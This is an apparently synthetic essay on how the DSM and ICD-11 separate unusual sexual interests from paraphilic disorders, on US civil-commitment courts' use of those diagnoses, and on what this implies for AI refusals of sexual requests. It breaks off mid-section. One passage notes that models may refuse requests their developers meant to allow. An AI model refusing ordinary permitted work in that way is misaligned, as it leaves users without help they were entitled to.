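# Unusual sexual interests, paraphilic disorders and which sexual requests AI systems should refuse

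## How the DSM separates an unusual interest from a disorder

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of mental disorders, which clinicians in the United States have used to classify patients since 1952. The fifth edition, DSM-5, published in 2013, distinguished paraphilias from paraphilic disorders, which earlier editions had not done. A paraphilia is an intense and persistent sexual interest outside the usual range, such as an interest in shoes, cross-dressing or bondage, and is not in itself a disorder. It becomes a paraphilic disorder if it distresses the person or impairs their life, or if the person has acted on it with someone who did not consent.

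People ask chatbots and image generators for sexual stories, role-play, pictures and advice, some of it conventional and some not, and the companies that build these systems have to decide which requests to refuse. The psychiatric distinction between an unusual interest and a disorder is a natural candidate for guiding that decision, because it is public, specialists have argued over it for decades, and it is meant to separate the merely strange from the harmful. Whether it suits this purpose depends on exactly what it classifies.

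### The definition and the two criteria

The association defines a paraphilia as any "intense and persistent" sexual interest apart from the usual one, which it describes as an interest in genital contact or foreplay with people who consent, are "physically mature" and are "phenotypically normal". The last phrase roughly means having an ordinary body. The definition thus includes a description of typical sexual interest. *Paraphilias in the DSM-5* (Beech, Miner and Thornton, 2016) points out that no earlier edition had defined normal sexual behaviour.

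*Proposed Changes for DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria Affecting Several or All Paraphilic Disorders* (Blanchard, 2012), by the psychologist who chaired the drafting group, divides paraphilias into those about activities, such as whipping or immobilizing a partner, and those about targets, such as children, animals or rubber items. For people whose sexual interests are all faint because of advanced age or illness, it allows a paraphilia to mean an unusual interest at least as strong as their interest in ordinary sex.

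A diagnosis of paraphilic disorder requires meeting two criteria. Criterion A is recurrent, intense arousal that lasts at least six months and shows in fantasies, urges or behaviour. Criterion B covers the consequences of that arousal. If a person meets only Criterion A, the clinician "ascertains" a paraphilia, a word Blanchard's group chose so that healthy people would not be described as diagnosed.

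DSM-5 has criteria for eight named disorders, and Criterion B comes in three versions. The psychiatrist First (2014), in *DSM-5 and Paraphilic Disorders*, sets them out as follows:

- Four disorders concern interests that may involve nonconsenting people. They are voyeuristic disorder (watching unsuspecting people undress or have sex), exhibitionistic disorder (exposing one's genitals to unsuspecting people), frotteuristic disorder (touching or rubbing against people who have not agreed to it) and sexual sadism disorder (arousal from another person's suffering). A person meets Criterion B by acting on the urges with a nonconsenting person, or by suffering clinically significant distress or impairment because of them.
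- Three concern interests that need no unwilling participant: sexual masochism disorder, fetishistic disorder (objects, or a very specific focus on a nongenital body part) and transvestic disorder (cross-dressing). Here only distress or impairment counts.
- Pedophilic disorder has a version to itself. The arousal concerns prepubescent children, generally aged 13 or younger, and the person must be at least 16 and at least five years older than the child. Criterion B requires that the person has acted on the urges, or that the urges or fantasies cause marked distress or interpersonal difficulty.

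The criteria for pedophilic disorder don't mention a nonconsenting person, and any sexual act with a child counts toward the diagnosis. Blanchard explains that a child may not be unaware, unwilling or resisting in the everyday sense of those words, so a test based on them would miss some abuse. Two residual categories, "other specified" and "unspecified", cover the dozens of rarer interests that don't have their own criteria in the manual.

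The general definition of a paraphilic disorder does not quite match the diagnostic criteria. The definition includes "personal harm, or risk of harm, to others", while Criterion B for sadism refers to a nonconsenting person. A man who injures a partner who agreed to the risk therefore meets the definition but not the criterion. Clinicians may be able to work with this mismatch, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to apply the DSM's distinction elsewhere, because a test of harm and a test of consent can give different answers.

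### Two people put through the criteria

A man who has been strongly aroused by women's shoes since his teens meets Criterion A, because his arousal is recurrent and intense and has lasted far longer than six months. If it causes him no distress and his work and relationships are in good order, he does not meet Criterion B, so he has a fetishistic interest but no disorder. If he loses his job because he misses work to look for shoes, the same interest now impairs him, and a clinician could diagnose fetishistic disorder. Shame may also be enough, but the association's fact sheet on the change specifies that the distress must be the person's own and more than a reaction to society's disapproval. Few people could confidently separate their own distress from their reaction to that disapproval.

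A man who for the past year has ridden crowded trains to press himself against strangers, because it intensely arouses him, has frotteuristic disorder. His year of recurrent arousal meets Criterion A. He meets Criterion B because the strangers did not consent, whether or not he feels guilty. If he had the same fantasies but never touched anyone, and the fantasies did not trouble him, he would have a paraphilia but not a disorder. If he had groped one passenger while drunk, with no history of such arousal, he would have committed an assault without having a paraphilia.

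Many sex offenders do not have a paraphilic disorder. First cites a study of 113 male sex offenders in which only 58 percent had one, and another of more than 1,000 men who had molested children, of whom fewer than a third showed a pedophilic pattern of arousal. Many offenders act out of opportunity, intoxication or general disregard for others. DSM-5 therefore reworded Criterion A. DSM-IV had listed "fantasies, sexual urges, or behaviors", and some evaluators took this to mean that a crime alone could establish the diagnosis. The new wording requires a pattern of arousal and treats behaviour as one possible sign of it. Pedophilic disorder kept the older wording by accident, because the association's trustees rejected a broader revision of that diagnosis and the text reverted to the earlier version.

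The correction is incomplete even for the other disorders. Explanatory passages elsewhere in DSM-5 let a clinician infer the paraphilia from repeated acts when a person denies it, and First objects that this conflicts with the evidence about offenders. Blanchard defends the inference, arguing that repetition is informative. He says a threshold of three or more victims aged 14 or younger identifies pedophilic disorder with a specificity of at least 90 percent, meaning that it wrongly identifies at most one in ten men who do not have the disorder. Both can be right, since many acts of one kind are better evidence of a lasting pattern than a single act.

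### From DSM-III to the 2022 revision

The first two editions of the manual listed "sexual deviations", including homosexuality. The association removed homosexuality in 1973, and in DSM-III, published in 1980, it replaced "sexual deviation" with "paraphilia". *Paraphilic disorders* (Figueiredo, Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes the new term as an attempt to reduce stigma. The division into Criterion A and Criterion B dates from the 1987 revision, DSM-III-R. Criterion B has changed since then, while Criterion A has stayed fairly stable.

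Blanchard gives its wording in each edition. The two men from the examples show the effect of the changes, assuming that both act on their interest and neither is distressed or impaired.

| Edition | What Criterion B required | Contented shoe fetishist | Untroubled man who rubs against strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III-R (1987) | Having acted on the urges, or marked distress | Disorder | Disorder |
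| DSM-IV (1994) | Clinically significant distress or impairment | No disorder | No disorder, on a literal reading |
| DSM-IV-TR (2000) | Fetishism: distress or impairment. Frotteurism: having acted, or distress or interpersonal difficulty | No disorder | Disorder |
| DSM-5 (2013) | Fetishism: distress or impairment. Frotteurism: having acted with a nonconsenting person, or distress or impairment | Paraphilia, no disorder | Disorder |

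Under the wording of DSM-IV, a fetishist who was content with his interest stopped having a disorder in 1994, nearly twenty years before DSM-5, which usually gets the credit. The same wording meant that the man on the trains had no diagnosis either, which nobody had wanted. Michael First attributes the mistake to an effort to give disorders throughout the manual the same clause about clinical significance. The next revision fixed it by treating interests that can have victims separately from those that do not.

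DSM-5 mainly added new terms. Under DSM-IV, a man who was happy with his fetish did not have a paraphilia, because the word meant a disorder that required distress or impairment. Kenneth Zucker, who chaired the DSM-5 work group on sexual disorders, mocked this in Psychiatric Times' *DSM5* (2010), an exchange with Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who had led the work on DSM-IV. Zucker wrote that a man could regularly masturbate into rubber boots and not be a fetishist unless it bothered or impaired him. Well-adjusted people with paraphilias, he wrote, had been "defined out of existence". The new terms let clinicians and researchers describe such people without calling them ill.

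The drafters also hoped the change would reduce stigma, but First doubts that it will. For more than three decades doctors and lawyers had understood "paraphilia" to mean a pathology, and judges and juries may not notice that the word's meaning has changed. The confusion could hurt people in custody disputes and in the American courts that have relied on these diagnoses to detain people after their prison sentences. The National Coalition for Sexual Freedom, an American advocacy group, is more hopeful. Its *DSM Revisions* page reports a sharp rise in the success of "kinky parents" in custody cases after the draft criteria became public, but it gives no figures, and the group had campaigned for the change. According to *A brief unstructured literature review on the history of paraphilias*, the World Health Organization went further and removed fetishism and consensual sadomasochism altogether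 from ICD-11, its current classification of diseases.

The American Psychiatric Association published a text revision, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. According to the *Preface to DSM-5-TR*, the revision modified the criteria for more than 70 disorders, "mostly for clarity", and updated the descriptive text throughout. It did not change the distinction between a paraphilia and a disorder. The passages that NCSF reproduces from the new edition define both terms in the same words as the 2013 edition. They also include the remark that many people who call themselves fetishists report no impairment, and so have an interest but not a disorder.

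### Objections to the line

Critics have mostly objected to Criterion A and to the decision to define unusual interests as any that fall outside a description of usual ones. Moser and Kleinplatz (2020) argue that "paraphilia" has no accepted definition and that the concept "has outlived its usefulness". In *Defining Paraphilia*, Hinderliter (2010) examined the reasons psychiatrists gave for keeping the paraphilias in DSM-III after homosexuality was removed, and found them tenuous. The drafting history of DSM-5 lends some support to these criticisms. Blanchard's proposed text limited typical partners to those "between the ages of physical maturity and physical decline", which would have made an intense attraction to elderly people a paraphilia. The published text has no upper age limit, so the classification of this attraction changed only because the wording did.

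*How Anomalous Are Paraphilic Interests?* (Joyal, 2014) reports a survey in which 1,516 adults from the general population rated 54 sexual fantasies, many of them outside the DSM's description of typical interest. Joyal called a fantasy anomalous if fewer than 2.3 percent of people had it and atypical if fewer than 15.9 percent did. These cutoffs are the shares of a normal distribution that lie more than two and more than one standard deviations below the mean. The only anomalous fantasy was sex with a child aged 12 or younger. Four more were atypical among both men and women: sex with an animal, urinating on a partner, being urinated on by a partner, and wearing the clothes of the other sex. Every other fantasy was too common among men, women or both to count as unusual for everyone.

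A fantasy is much weaker than a persistent interest, so the survey does not show that paraphilias in the DSM's sense are common. Joyal replies that the manual leaves "intense" and "persistent" undefined, and that men rated about half of the fantasies that were not atypical among them as more intense than their average. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but it does not settle how many people would meet Criterion A. The survey is more useful for showing how much rare fantasies can differ. The five rarest include one about the abuse of a child and one about a man or woman wearing clothes associated with the other sex, and hardly anyone would treat these two alike.

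Joyal would replace the notion of paraphilia with a single category for any sexual interest, conventional or not, that distresses or impairs a person. Clinicians would then not need to define normal sex. Fedoroff (2011), in *Forensic and Diagnostic Concerns Arising From the Proposed DSM-5 Criteria*, had a related worry that "ascertainment" allows an examiner to label anyone whose tastes differ from the examiner's own.

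The defenders reply that research needs the category. Blanchard argues that scientists may have good reason to distinguish normative from non-normative interests, and that the split lets them do so without treating non-normative interests as illnesses. Frances, answering Zucker in Psychiatric Times, saw no reason to label harmless urges as mental disorders and thought psychiatrists had enough to do with real suffering. Neither side thinks a harmless interest is a disorder, but they disagree about whether a manual of disorders should have a name for it.

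The DSM's distinction is harder to defend on empirical grounds. Beech and colleagues note that the paraphilic disorders lacked adequate field trials, the studies in which clinicians try out criteria on patients before publication. They also cite research in which a diagnosis of pedophilia was unrelated to long-term reoffending. Blanchard's threshold of three victims does not address this problem, because it is meant to identify a disorder, not to predict behaviour. The distinction is best read as a considered judgment about when a sexual interest warrants clinical attention, and it has not been shown to separate dangerous people from safe ones.

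### What an AI refusal is, and who decides on it

An AI system refuses a request when it declines to produce all or part of what a user asks for. A chatbot might refuse entirely by replying that it will not write a sexual scene. It might refuse in part by writing the love story but ending the chapter before the sex, or by explaining a sexual practice in medical terms but declining to act it out in role-play.

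Which requests an AI system refuses depends on the developer, the deployer and the model itself. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It decides in general terms what the model should decline, trains the model accordingly, and may add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The deployer is a business that builds a product on a developer's model, such as a homework helper or a companion app for adults. It can set some of the rules within limits the developer fixes, so the same request may succeed in one product and fail in another. The model learns its behaviour from a great many examples, and nobody has written down an answer to each possible request, so it may refuse requests its developer meant to allow or allow ones its developer meant to stop.

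Rules for refusing sexual content can rest on different grounds. An atypicality-based rule prohibits content because it serves an unusual interest. An explicitness-based rule prohibits graphic content, whatever interest it serves. A harm-based rule prohibits content because producing it is likely to injure or wrong someone.

Rules based on atypicality, explicitness and harm give different results in simple cases. If the man with the shoe collection asks for a mild story in which one adult admires another's boots, only the atypicality-based rule gives a reason to refuse. If a married couple ask for a graphic account of conventional sex, only the explicitness-based rule does. If someone asks for a suggestive but tame story about a named colleague to pass around the office, the request is neither unusual nor graphic, and only the harm-based rule gives a reason to refuse.

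The DSM's Criterion A tests whether an interest is atypical. A developer who used the manual's paraphilias as a list of things to refuse would be applying only Criterion A, and refusing people whom the manual describes as healthy. Criterion B is closer to a test of harm, but it covers two kinds. Acting with a nonconsenting person harms someone else, while distress harms the person who has the interest. A clinician who finds such distress offers help, so it would be odd for a chatbot to treat it as a reason to turn the person away.

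The absence of a disorder does not make content acceptable either. Under the criteria, a man who is sexually aroused by children has a paraphilia but no disorder if he has never acted on the attraction and is not troubled by it. An AI system should still refuse to write sexual material about children for him.

A clinician applying the DSM has interviews, a history that covers at least six months, and some knowledge of how the patient lives and what the patient has done, while an AI system often has only a few typed lines. The same words could come from someone with a lifelong fetish, a novelist who finds the subject dull, or a teenager who is curious for one evening. A single request for a story is even weaker evidence of a lasting sexual pattern than a criminal record, which is itself uncertain. A request also has features that the criteria don't cover: whether the people in it are real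 or invented, how old they are, and what the user could do with the result. Psychiatrists drew the DSM's line to sort patients by lasting patterns, and it is an open question which parts of it, if any, can also be used to judge individual requests.

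## The World Health Organization's removal of consensual interests from its list

The eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) dropped three diagnoses that concerned solitary or consensual sex: fetishism, fetishistic transvestism (cross-dressing for sexual excitement) and sadomasochism. WHO's 194 member states have agreed to use the ICD when they report health statistics, and many governments also use it to decide which care they must provide free or at a reduced price. DSM-5 still has named disorders for these interests, although someone who is content with their fetish does not meet its criteria.

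Health ministers approved ICD-11 at the World Health Assembly on 25 May 2019, and countries began using it for reporting on 1 January 2022, according to WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024). *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases* (Krueger, Reed and colleagues, 2017) explains what changes WHO's working group on sexual disorders wanted and why. The group had some ties to the DSM. Richard Krueger had also served on the DSM-5 subgroup for paraphilias, and Michael First, who had criticized parts of DSM-5, was a consultant to WHO. But the group worked for a public health agency, and its members came from countries as different as Bahrain, Brazil, India and South Africa.

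### What ICD-10 listed and what replaced it

ICD-10, which WHO's members approved in 1990, had a section called "disorders of sexual preference". It defined fetishistic transvestism as the "wearing of clothes of the opposite sex principally to obtain sexual excitement", and the guidelines did not require that this trouble anyone. Occasional sadomasochism did not count as a disorder, but it did if it was the person's most important source of stimulation or necessary for gratification. A couple who preferred bondage to any other kind of sex therefore met the definition of a mental disorder even if they were happy.

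Krueger (2015), in *Paraphilic Disorders in ICD-11*, a talk to forensic clinicians in California, said that ICD-10 applied the diagnosis to anyone with a preferential pattern of arousal, with or without distress, dysfunction or action. That is a fair description of fetishistic transvestism and sadomasochism, but a little too sweeping for fetishism. The guidelines for fetishism said that fantasies became a disorder only if they led to rituals that interfered with intercourse and caused distress.

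Some governments had already dropped these diagnoses. Denmark removed sadomasochism from its national list in 1995, and Sweden, Norway and Finland removed all three diagnoses between 2009 and 2011. Krueger and colleagues call these removals unusual and interpret them as criticism of the ICD. They also cite a 2006 paper by Reiersøl and Skeid, which argued that the three diagnoses stigmatized people for consensual behaviour, and that any shame these people felt might come from society's disapproval.

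The new section is called "paraphilic disorders". The table shows where the old categories went.

| In ICD-10 | In ICD-11 |
|---|---|
| Fetishism, fetishistic transvestism, sadomasochism | No category of their own. With marked distress or a significant risk of injury or death: paraphilic disorder involving solitary behaviour or consenting individuals |
| Exhibitionism, voyeurism, paedophilia | Exhibitionistic, voyeuristic and pedophilic disorder |
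| Sadism toward an unwilling person, as part of sadomasochism | Coercive sexual sadism disorder |
| Frotteurism, as an example under "other disorders" | Frotteuristic disorder |
| Sexual interest in animals or corpses, as examples under "other disorders" | Other paraphilic disorder involving non-consenting individuals |

Coercive sexual sadism disorder, the most revealing addition, requires a sustained pattern of arousal focused on making a nonconsenting person suffer. ICD-10 had put a man who enjoyed spanking a willing partner under the same heading as a man who was aroused by torturing an unwilling one. The working group expected the new diagnosis to be useful in forensic clinics, and cited studies in which between 37 and 75 percent of people who had committed sexually motivated homicides were sexual sadists.

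### The adopted wording

WHO's members adopted the 2017 proposal almost unchanged. The medical-coding site Find-A-Code reproduces the current text, and the general definition there differs from the proposal's only in spelling. The site's page *6D33 Coercive sexual sadism disorder* keeps the sentence that excludes consensual sadism and masochism. Its page *6D36 Paraphilic disorder involving solitary behaviour or consenting individuals* lists the three old terms as synonyms marked "deprecated", so a clerk who searches for "fetishism" will find a category that doesn't apply to most fetishists.

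One definition did change, that of the residual category for nonconsensual interests. The proposal's version covered "others whose age or status renders them unwilling or unable to consent". The adopted text, in Find-A-Code's *6D35 Other paraphilic disorder involving non-consenting individuals*, shortens this to "others who are unwilling or unable to consent". The new wording is better, since an adult who refuses sex does so by choice and not because of age or status. The change makes little practical difference, because the general definition kept the longer phrase.

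A more important change came earlier, between the draft that Krueger presented in 2015 and the 2017 proposal. Under the draft, a consensual interest could count as a disorder if it carried a significant risk of injury or death, without specifying whose. The 2017 proposal and the adopted text specify injury to the person or to the partner. ICD-11 therefore has a category for a man who seriously injures a partner who agreed to the risk. The DSM's definition and its criterion for sadism conflict on this case.

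### The working group's reasoning

The ICD exists so that governments can see where illness occurs and organize care for it. The working group therefore asked whether countries had any reason to count people with a given arousal pattern, or clinicians any reason to treat them. They have no reason to do either when the behaviour is private, harms nobody, and nobody seeks treatment for it. The group concluded that fetishism, transvestism and sadomasochism were variants of sexual arousal, and that WHO had no justification for asking its members to collect statistics on them.

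People without a disorder may still want help with their sex lives. ICD-10 already had codes for visits to a clinician by people who were not ill, and the proposals for ICD-11 included codes for counselling about sexual knowledge and attitudes, a patient's sexual behaviour, and a couple's sexual relationship. If a husband wants to try bondage and his wife does not, a counsellor can see them both and record the visit without calling either of them disordered. Such codes weaken the practical argument for keeping the old diagnoses, that people need a label to get help, but only where the health system pays for visits recorded under them, which the ICD cannot guarantee.

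The group took its third principle from ICD-10, which excluded "social deviance or conflict alone, without personal dysfunction" from the definition of mental disorder. The old section on sexual preference had been hard to reconcile with that exclusion for decades. Krueger and colleagues also support the principle by noting that authorities have at times used psychiatric diagnoses to harass, silence or imprison people who broke social norms. A diagnosis that neither identifies a need for treatment nor helps to track a health problem may do little except convey disapproval.

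The working group considered removing the whole section on paraphilias, as Moser and Kleinplatz had urged for diagnostic manuals. It kept the interests that involve nonconsenting people because acting on them harms others, which it counted as a form of dysfunction, and because treatment might prevent further offences. It cited a sample of 5,223 sex offenders treated in North America, 43 percent of whom had a diagnosis of pedophilia, and an Austrian sample of 114 men imprisoned for child molestation, 74 percent of whom had at least one paraphilic diagnosis. Such figures vary a lot between studies, and First cites a much lower one. They support offering offenders treatment, but they don't show that listing a disorder reduces crime.

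### Distress that comes from other people's rejection

To diagnose a disorder involving a solitary or consensual interest, ICD-11 requires either marked distress about the arousal pattern or a significant risk of injury or death. The distress must be "not simply a consequence of rejection or feared rejection" by others. The working group added this condition so that clinicians could not base a diagnosis on distress caused only by stigma.

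A man with a strong interest in women's shoes does not have a paraphilic disorder if he is miserable only because his wife found out and is disgusted, and would otherwise be content with the interest. A clinician could use one of the counselling codes. If he has become depressed, then under the 2017 guidelines, the clinician should diagnose the depression. If his wife does not mind but he hates being unable to enjoy sex unless shoes are involved, his distress is about the arousal itself, and he could be diagnosed with a paraphilic disorder.

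Most real cases will be less clear, because people absorb the attitudes of those around them. The guidelines rule out a diagnosis only if the distress is "entirely attributable" to rejection, so they lean toward allowing one when the causes are mixed. They also forbid using the category for people distressed about being homosexual or bisexual, whatever the source of the distress. That exception is easy to defend historically, but it suggests that the group did not fully trust the general test to keep stigma from influencing diagnoses.

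The protection does not cover interests in people who cannot or do not consent. A man who is attracted to children, has never acted on it and is in anguish over the fear of discovery can be diagnosed with pedophilic disorder, because that diagnosis does not depend on the source of the distress. WHO evidently wanted such men to be able to get treatment.

Unlike the DSM, ICD-11 also has no six-month minimum, which Krueger and colleagues say lacks specific empirical support, and it does not count impairment at work or in the family as a separate ground for diagnosis. If the shoe fetishist loses his job because he spends his days looking for shoes, but isn't distressed about it, he has a disorder under DSM-5 but not under ICD-11.

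The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that some clinicians at the 2017 meeting of the World Psychiatric Association thought the proposal went too far and did too little for patients who suffer deeply from solitary sexual behaviour. A British psychiatrist gave the example of a person who is distressed because he cannot enjoy sex without a particular object. Krueger replied that the category for solitary or consensual behaviour would cover that patient, and he was right under the wording WHO later adopted. The patient could still be diagnosed, though the diagnosis would no longer be called "fetishism". The objection is stronger for the cheerful man who lost his job, and for patients whose distress comes entirely from rejection and whose health system does not pay for counselling.

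### Why a risk of injury still counts

The group's standard example of a dangerous consensual interest is asphyxophilia, sexual arousal from restricted breathing, which can kill a person who practises it alone. Someone who does this regularly may feel no distress and involve nobody else, so the case would not fall under the classification on grounds of distress or lack of consent. The working group included it because its idea of dysfunction covers harm to oneself as well as to others. It did not count social exclusion as such harm, for the same reason that it discounted distress caused by rejection.

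The 2017 guidelines limit this ground to risks "directly and immediately connected" to the behaviour. A presumed higher chance of catching a sexually transmitted infection is not enough, but consensual sadism qualifies if it causes injuries that need medical treatment. Without some such limit, a clinician who disapproved of an interest could nearly always find a remote danger in it, and diagnosis would again depend on disapproval.

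### How little rarity mattered

ICD-11 still describes all paraphilic disorders as patterns of "atypical" arousal. But the working group did not use unusualness to decide which interests were disorders, and the figures it cited suggest that this would have been a poor criterion.

In a representative Australian study by Richters and colleagues, 1.8 percent of sexually active people (2.2 percent of men and 1.3 percent of women) had taken part in bondage, discipline, dominance and submission or sadomasochism in the previous year. The psychologist Michael Seto has suggested that between 1 and 3 percent of men are pedophiles. The first figure covers one year's behaviour in both sexes, while the second estimates a lasting attraction in men, but they are too close for a rarity cutoff to separate the two interests reliably. WHO removed consensual sadomasochism from its list and kept pedophilia.

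How unusual an interest looks also depends heavily on whether a survey measures fantasy or practice, because many more people fantasize about something than do it in a given year. In Joyal's survey of fantasies, only sex with a child fell below the 2.3 percent cutoff, but the Australian figure for sadomasochistic practice would fall below it too. Anyone writing a rule against "rare" interests would have to choose between such measures, and the choice would greatly affect which interests the rule covered.

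If an interest involved someone who had not consented, WHO treated its being common as a reason to list it separately in ICD-11. WHO named frotteurism because it is among the most common paraphilic disorders in clinical studies. It put interests in corpses and animals into a residual category because they are not common or well researched enough to need their own names.

### What a refusal rule can borrow

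A developer that used ICD-11 as its list of forbidden subjects would have no reason to refuse a story about a shoe fetish, a cross-dressing husband or a couple who enjoy bondage. That is a better result than a list of the DSM's paraphilias would give. WHO asked what harm an interest does and to whom, which is also a sensible question for a developer. WHO's requirement that a risk of injury be direct makes sense for developers too. Instructions for restricting one's own breathing could kill the person who asked for them, while the possibility that erotic fiction coarsens its readers is closer to the remote dangers that WHO told clinicians to disregard.

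The list would still make a poor rule for which requests AI systems should refuse. It covers only harm that arises from a sustained, atypical pattern of arousal, and many sexual crimes involve no such pattern. Someone who wants help pressuring a date into ordinary sex may have no disorder under any classification. ICD-11 also deals with what arouses people and what they do to others, and it gives no guidance on whether a fictional character can count as a nonconsenting person.

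Even a well-drafted rule depends on the people who apply it. In *The Influence of Clinician Gender and Attitudes on Judgments*, Fresán, Keeley and colleagues (2022) gave 1,101 clinicians written cases that either clearly met the ICD-11 requirements or clearly did not. One of the cases that did not meet them described a man who practised consensual sadism with simulated coercion. The clinicians generally told the two kinds apart. But in an earlier study by an overlapping team, which also used cases of intermediate severity, clinicians tended to judge merely unusual behaviour to be disordered. The participants had the new requirements to refer to, and most were psychiatrists or psychologists. The people who write and grade training examples for an AI system usually have less expertise in sexuality. A developer who adopts a rule based on consent and injury would do well to check whether those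 people are instead judging requests by how strange they seem.

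## American courts that used the diagnosis to detain people

By 2011, twenty American states and the federal government had passed laws that let them hold certain sex offenders in secure hospitals after their prison sentences end. The government must show that the offender has a mental condition that makes him likely to offend again, and it usually relies on a DSM diagnosis as evidence of that condition. The courts that apply these laws have left a fuller record of using psychiatrists' distinction between unusual sexual interests and disorders than any other institution that decides what to permit or forbid. Much of the criticism of this practice comes from people who wrote the DSM.

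### Why the courts needed a diagnosis

Washington State passed the first of these "sexually violent predator" laws in 1990. In *Paraphilia NOS, Nonconsent* (2011), Allen Frances and Michael First, who had edited DSM-IV, trace the laws to an earlier sentencing reform. States had replaced open-ended sentences with fixed ones to make punishment more consistent, and had set the term for rape at about seven years, the average of what judges had been imposing. The most dangerous men now got out much earlier than they would have before, and some committed horrible crimes. The Constitution did not allow states to add prison time to a sentence already served, so the new laws extended the states' long-standing practice of committing dangerous mentally ill people to hospitals.

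Kansas passed a similar law in 1994 and first used it against Leroy Hendricks, who had a history of sexual offences against children going back to 1955. He had served nearly ten years for offences against two 13-year-old boys and was about to be released. He agreed with the state's doctor that he had pedophilia, and testified that he could not control the urge when he was "stressed out". A jury unanimously found that he met the law's definition. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his commitment by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997).

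The majority held that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough to justify indefinite commitment. The state must also prove a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that makes it difficult or impossible for the person to control his behaviour. Without this requirement, a state could detain any criminal who seemed likely to reoffend. The justices let legislatures define the condition, and said that legal definitions need not match medical ones. But they also relied on the fact that psychiatrists classify pedophilia as a serious mental disorder. Five years later, in *Kansas v. Crane*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had exposed himself to two adults. It required the abnormality to be severe enough to distinguish him from a "dangerous but typical recidivist".

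Commitment did not legally depend on the DSM, but in practice it nearly always did. Frances and First argue that the states' definitions were too vague to distinguish one person from another, and that evaluators and judges relied on the manual because they had nothing better. The DSM itself warned that a diagnosis is usually not enough to establish a mental disorder for legal purposes. The Kansas legislature had made expert witnesses' task harder by describing the people it wanted to detain as having no mental disease that would qualify them for ordinary commitment, so the experts had to find a disorder of some other kind.

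### The misplaced "or"

Some evaluators read the words "or behaviors" in DSM-IV's Criterion A as allowing a diagnosis based on a crime alone. DSM-III-R had required "recurrent intense sexual urges and fantasies", and a March 1993 draft of DSM-IV kept that wording. The words "or behaviors" were not added until the version published in May 1994.

First and Halon (2008), in *Use of DSM Paraphilia Diagnoses in Sexually Violent Predator Commitment Cases*, explain the change as a side effect. After the standard clause about distress and impairment replaced the words about acting on the urges in Criterion B, the editors added "behaviors" to Criterion A because behaviour usually brings these people to a clinician's attention, and nobody intended to change who had a paraphilia.

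But some evaluators then diagnosed men from their crimes. First and Halon quote a California expert who wrote that an offender "clearly" had a paraphilia because he had committed four rapes in seven years. The expert added that the man had been physically aroused during the attacks, but that is true of many rapists and doesn't explain why they did it. In a Washington case, an evaluator described assaults between 1979 and 1992 as central to the disorder that was supposed to explain them. This reasoning is circular, and it removes the distinction the Hendricks ruling rests on, because every repeat offender would qualify for a diagnosis.

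First and Frances admitted the error in a 2008 editorial, *Issues for DSM-V*, calling it the manual's only "outright mistake." DSM-5 corrected it, but not for pedophilic disorder, which Beech and colleagues identify as the most common paraphilic diagnosis in commitment cases.

First and Halon proposed that evaluators proceed in three steps:

1. Establish that the man has the arousal pattern, using evidence beyond the offences themselves.
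2. Show that the offences resulted from that pattern, after considering other causes such as intoxication, mania or a general disregard for others.
3. Present evidence on whether he has difficulty controlling himself.

They doubted that any expert could testify about the third step with certainty. The American Psychiatric Association had written that the line between an irresistible impulse and one a person merely fails to resist is probably "no sharper than that between twilight and dusk".

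Some of the evidence they would accept at the first step is innocent in itself, such as a consenting partner's report that the man repeatedly asked to act out rape scenes. A report like this may help explain a convicted rapist's crimes, but it would be very poor evidence that someone with no such record is dangerous.

### The "nonconsent" label

DSM-IV had 46 "not otherwise specified" (NOS) categories, which had no diagnostic criteria and were for patients who did not fit any named diagnosis. The examples under paraphilia NOS included obscene phone calls and sexual interest in corpses. The editors deliberately left out rape, but evaluators in commitment cases still diagnosed rapists with "paraphilia NOS, nonconsent".

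Dennis Doren, who wrote a handbook for these evaluators, argued that DSM-IV already covered rape because its opening description of the paraphilias mentioned "children or other nonconsenting persons". Frances and First reply that this description only summarized the eight named paraphilias, and that the phrase referred to the victims of pedophiles, exhibitionists, voyeurs and frotteurs. *Inventing Diagnosis for Civil Commitment of Rapists* describes a Wisconsin case in which Doren testified that a man nearing the end of a 20-year sentence had the disorder. Doren acknowledged that the psychiatric community did not recognize it and that he had created it because he saw a gap.

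Judges accepted the label more readily than the manual's editors did. King and colleagues (2014) reviewed the case law and found that every court that ruled on the label's admissibility between 2008 and 2011 admitted it. Most courts also found it sufficient to support a commitment. First and Halon report that the wider NOS category was the second most common paraphilic diagnosis among convicted sex offenders, after pedophilia. In a study of 450 offenders considered for commitment in Florida, an NOS diagnosis was more strongly correlated with a recommendation to commit than any other psychiatric diagnosis.

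DSM-5 replaced the category with "other specified paraphilic disorder" and "unspecified paraphilic disorder". Under the former, the clinician writes in the name of the interest, and First worries that judges and jurors will mistake that name for an official diagnosis. In *Using DSM-5 to Diagnose Controversial Paraphilias*, a training talk for forensic clinicians, Flinton and D'Orazio (2016) expected "other specified" to replace the old category in many of its uses, including for arousal to coercion. They pointed out that DSM-5 itself calls the residual categories "indispensible", since no list can cover every sexual interest, and that failing to diagnose a real disorder is also an error. That is a good argument for having the category in a clinic, but in a commitment hearing the diagnosis is supposed to limit whom the state can detain, and a category without criteria can hardly do that.

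### Counting victims and measuring agreement

The DSM-5 drafting group also proposed putting victim counts, including Blanchard's threshold of three, into the criteria for several disorders. The association refused because clinicians did not broadly agree on them. The threshold remained in the explanatory text for voyeuristic, exhibitionistic, frotteuristic and sexual sadism disorders, where acting on the urges with three or more victims on separate occasions can count as "recurrent" behaviour.

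According to First, the proposal came from a single study of phallometric testing, which measures a man's erections while he looks at or listens to sexual material. The study was about detecting pedophilia, and none of its subjects had any of the four disorders to which the number now applies. The text for pedophilic disorder gives no number. The explanatory text also received much less review than the criteria, although lawyers and expert witnesses search both for support.

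It is also unclear whether two evaluators would reach the same diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's field trials for DSM-5 covered 23 disorders and 2,246 patients, but it did not fund any for the paraphilic disorders. The trials of these diagnoses for DSM-III-R and DSM-IV included three patients in total, according to a count by Blanchard that Beech and colleagues cite.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

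κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

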